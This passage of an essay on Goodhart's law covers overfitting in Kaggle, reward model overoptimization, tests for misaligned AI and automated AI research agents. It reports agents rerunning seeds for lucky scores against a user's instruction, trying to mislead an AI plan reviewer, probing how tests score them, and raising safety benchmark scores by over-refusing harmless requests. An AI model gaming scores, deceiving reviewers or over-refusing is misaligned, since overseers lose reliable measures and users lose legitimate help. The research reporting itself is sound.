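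The difference between the methods persisted with larger validation sets. The settings chosen by Bayesian optimization were 1.1 times as overfitted as those chosen by random search with 100 validation cases, and 3.3 times as overfitted with 5,000. Choosing the best of 250 candidates is only about 8 bits of selection, compared with 17 for the busiest Kaggle competition. The number of submissions is therefore a poor measure of optimization pressure unless one also knows the size of the test set and how the search uses the scores.

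AI agents now do the contestants' whole job. *MLE-bench* (2024) turned 75 Kaggle competitions into an offline test for them. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain must be luck on the test set, but the gain still suggests that the validation scores were misleading the agents.

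Hambardzumyan and colleagues then changed how their own agents got feedback by fixing the data splits, hiding the validation labels, keeping the scoring outside the agents' control and reserving a separate set for the final choice. On 30 of the competitions, the agents' average position rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, so extra search still helped a little. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, including bugs and lucky data splits, caused most of what earlier work called overfitting. This is probably the best evidence here for slow Goodharting under strong automated search, though it depends on carefully protecting the score.

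How much an agent overfits can also depend on its instructions and its access to the validation data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Claude agents developed models for eight datasets under a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. A fresh agent could largely match their results from a 32-token description of the strategy, without seeing the validation data. A description that short can hold little information about particular test cases, which may also explain why human researchers overfit so little. The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on held-out data, and the advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short description. The same kind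 of agent produced both results, but the instruction and the access changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Some agents try to exploit noise in the score without being encouraged to. In one automated research run in 2026, a Claude agent decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky result. In an informal experiment, a user told Claude that the true goal was performance on a separate test set and not to overfit the validation set. Claude's last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds.

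These are anecdotes, and the statistical damage is small. The best of 13 equally good entries typically beats their average by about 1.7 standard deviations of the noise, and each further try adds less. The greater harm is that the agent has stopped looking for a better model. Progress toward the goal can therefore stop while the sampling gap is still small, because luck has become the easiest way to raise the score.

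## What changes when the metric itself is wrong

Premise 4, that other optimization against a proxy resembles Kaggle's, is hardest to defend when the proxy has a specification gap as well as a sampling gap. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes an AI agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and learned to circle endlessly, collecting them, instead of finishing the race. Scoring that agent on a million more races would not have helped, because its public and private scores would both have been high and almost identical.

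*Take Goodhart Seriously* distinguishes misspecification from estimation error but applies the same reasoning about Goodhart's law to both. This is mathematically reasonable, because the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between proxy and goal is distributed, whatever its cause. In practice, though, estimation error is much easier to measure than misspecification. Kaggle measures estimation error with a private test set, but no equivalent test measures how far a metric departs from what people really want.

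### Learned reward models

Developers train many chatbots on a proxy of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then optimize the chatbot to score highly on the reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this can go. Human judgments are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. A small model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score was the goal. In the simplest experiments, a language model wrote n answers to a question and a small model picked the one it scored highest.

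The pressure that this applies is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the distribution of ordinary ones. Choosing the best of 35,247 independent draws, the number of submissions in Kaggle's voting competition, comes to about 9.5 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, so the two ranges are similar.

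The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. It puts the peak at d = α/2β and a complete loss of the gains at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at the best of 28 answers, for example, the best of about 35,000 would be no better than a random answer. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage, so the peak does not come at any fixed amount of pressure.

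One of their sample questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the rise and fall in gold score is clear only in averages over many questions.

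Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping. The regressional kind, with normally distributed noise, could not have caused the fall, because the goal would then keep rising with the proxy.

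The comparison with Kaggle is rough. Kaggle submissions resemble and build on each other, so they are not independent draws from a fixed source. Contestants also improve their models using the labelled training data, and a count of submissions does not separate that work from selection on the public score. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, and reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n selection to reach the same proxy score. Still, when the proxy is a learned model, a number of candidates that did little harm on Kaggle can be more than enough to reduce performance on the actual goal.

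This experiment is not a pure test of the specification gap either, because part of the gap between the proxy and the gold model came from limited data. The labels matched the gold model's standard exactly, and more of them made the proxy better. The gap still differed from Kaggle's, since scoring answers to more questions would not have fixed the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues point out that their setting omits another problem, the mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. More labels of the same kind would not remove that mismatch.

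Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory treats the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

Once K is well above log M, further optimization has no more information to use. In the theory's ideal case, where the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, further optimization then neither helps nor hurts. But a real reward model can be confidently wrong, so further optimization can lower the gold score.

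The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies chose among as many as 8,192 answers, which amounts to about 8 nats. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew about as the theory predicts, though for the smallest proxy the data could not distinguish √log M from log M. Either way, more data helps slowly. If every comparison is relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit on the gain by less than 40 percent. The theory's upper and lower bounds suggest that 300,000 comparisons can support between 6 and 13 nats, so they don't determine whether Kaggle's 9.5 would be too much. The experiments also used a model in place of people again, so they still leave out the mismatch between how people label answers and what they want.

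### Heavy-tailed errors

The worst possible fall depends on the largest errors in the proxy. With sampling error, the largest errors grow slowly as submissions increase. A submission that gets 60 percent of cases right has a standard error of about 1.9 points on the voting competition's 696 public cases. If contestants had made 35,247 independent, equally good submissions, the luckiest would typically have scored about 8 points too high. Ten times as many would have added only about another point.

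*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies whose errors have heavy tails, such as those of a power law. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A chatbot that produced them once in 100,000 answers would raise its average proxy score by at least 10, yet almost all its answers would be the same as before, and its KL divergence from the original chatbot would be less than 0.0002 nats. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would take at least 50 nats.

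Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep a chatbot close to its starting point, where they hope the reward model is reliable. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while being no better than the original model. Training may not find these policies, and the researchers think it's more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow.

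They also prove a result about plain selection, which is closer to Kaggle. This selection keeps only the candidates whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the survivors' average quality eventually returns to the average of all candidates, because nearly every candidate that passes a very high threshold does so through an enormous error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the survivors' average quality instead grows without limit.

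Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found nearly normal distributions. They also searched for text strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these in 1 percent of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues measured the reward itself, which only suggests what the error looks like. They also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice.

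*Take Goodhart Seriously* considers harmful tails a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a formal objective leaves so many things people care about unconstrained. This is a judgment, since nobody has measured those tails. The Kaggle study can't test it, because accuracy lies between 0 and 100 percent and its sampling error is close to normal, so one enormous error could not have put a bad submission at the top.

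### Choosing with a test or training on it

Defenders of the comparison with Kaggle rightly reply that contestants mostly trained their models on other data and used the public score to choose among them. Some alignment researchers argue that the difference between training a model on a measure and using the measure to choose among models matters just as much for a test that tries to detect misaligned AI.

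Suppose 10 percent of the developers' training ideas would produce an aligned model. They have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. If they train a model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, they will probably teach it to pass without making it aligned. The chance that it is aligned stays near 10 percent.

Suppose developers leave the test out of training. They train a model, test it, discard it if it fails and try another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, and developers would need between five and six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

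The improvement depends on how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones and on what share of ideas work. If only 1 percent of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass moves the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, which is still only about a 2 percent chance. In the first example, adding a second test as good as the 90 percent one, with independent errors, would raise the chance of alignment from 50 percent to 90 percent for a model that passes both.

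The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. But alignment might be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is still 50 percent likely to be aligned, but the chance falls to 10 percent if one model failed before it and to about 1 percent if two did. Redrawing until something passes would then be nearly pointless, because a model eventually passes even if none of the ideas work.

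In real searches, developers also use feedback. They build new ideas from the ones that scored well and try to get the highest score they can. That puts them somewhere between blind redrawing and training on the test, as Kaggle contestants were. The Kaggle result is some evidence that people can work this way for a long time without ruining a test, but it is weaker evidence about a test that misaligned models can learn to pass.

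Keeping a test out of training isn't always best, either. If training on the test made it useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, developers would still be better off than with the 50 percent they could get by redrawing. Whether training on a particular test would raise the share that much is an empirical question.

Redrawing the test, even perfectly, only preserves its existing relationship with the goal. In the selection result of Kwa and colleagues, nobody trains on the proxy, and the gains still disappear at high thresholds. The reply therefore works best when the pass mark is moderately demanding and the test is hard to pass by accident.

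### AI agents as alignment researchers

In August 2026, a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported an experiment that comes closer to the case people worry about. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to make other models safer. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

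For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents shared their results and knew the names of these benchmarks, but they never saw the test questions, and a separate benchmark stayed hidden from them. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

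The agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods for each failure. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further tests also worked on larger models and, in almost every case, in open-ended audits, where another AI invents new situations and talks with the model.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, which gives a rough version of the proxy and goal curves. A lower audit score indicates a safer method.

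| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods with benchmark scores near the middle achieved almost all the benefit, and those with the highest scores did little or no better in the audits. Performance on the goal appears to level off without falling, but Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they had only four methods per failure.

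The results were much worse when the agents optimized a single benchmark. In one run on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 71 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 percent on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks each optimized their own benchmark. Every team raised its score on that benchmark, but the winning method's average change on the benchmarks the team had not optimized was close to zero.

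These agents had found methods that suited one benchmark's way of posing the problem. They had not memorized test questions, because they never saw any, and a larger sample of the same kind of questions would not have fixed that weakness. If the other benchmarks represent the goal fairly, this is fast Goodharting caused by a specification gap.

Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise some of these scores. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 percent of the gap, while methods that passed a check for over-refusal closed 29 percent. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best submission scored 48 but failed the same check, and the best acceptable one scored 22. The researchers caught this problem because they had expected it, but they could not have added a check for a side effect they had not thought of.

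Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The count includes only cheating that an AI monitor caught, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, also reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test had tried to learn how the test scored them.

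The experiment supports a limited version of premise 4. Agents that made a few hundred attempts against several different benchmarks, with hidden tests and rule checks, achieved real improvement on the available measures. Similar agents working against a single benchmark improved little else, even though the sample was large enough.

### Benchmarks and the pace of AI progress

Fast Goodharting can be a reason to expect slower AI progress, although people usually cite it as a reason to fear powerful AI. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that surpasses people at everything. Reed writes that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that the data needed for most work outside coding do not exist. The internet has plenty of advice on running a company but no step-by-step record of someone doing it well. In Reed's view,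 simulations can't supply the missing data because they would have to include preferences that customers and rivals reveal only when they act.

AI researchers confined to a data centre would therefore have to judge their progress by benchmarks, and Reed expects the scores to keep rising after the improvement stops carrying over to the outside world. Reed's evidence is that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. A commenter on the essay replies that the ability to generalize might arrive suddenly, and that companies could collect enough data from industries where AI is easy to deploy.

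If Goodharting is usually slow, both this argument and the argument for danger are somewhat weaker. Benchmark gains would reflect real ability for longer, so automated researchers could make more progress before they needed the outside world. An optimist who cites the Kaggle study to show that proxies are safe to optimize is therefore also giving a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. But Reed is mostly worried about benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, and about skills for which no data exist. The Kaggle study provides little evidence about the first problem and none about the second.
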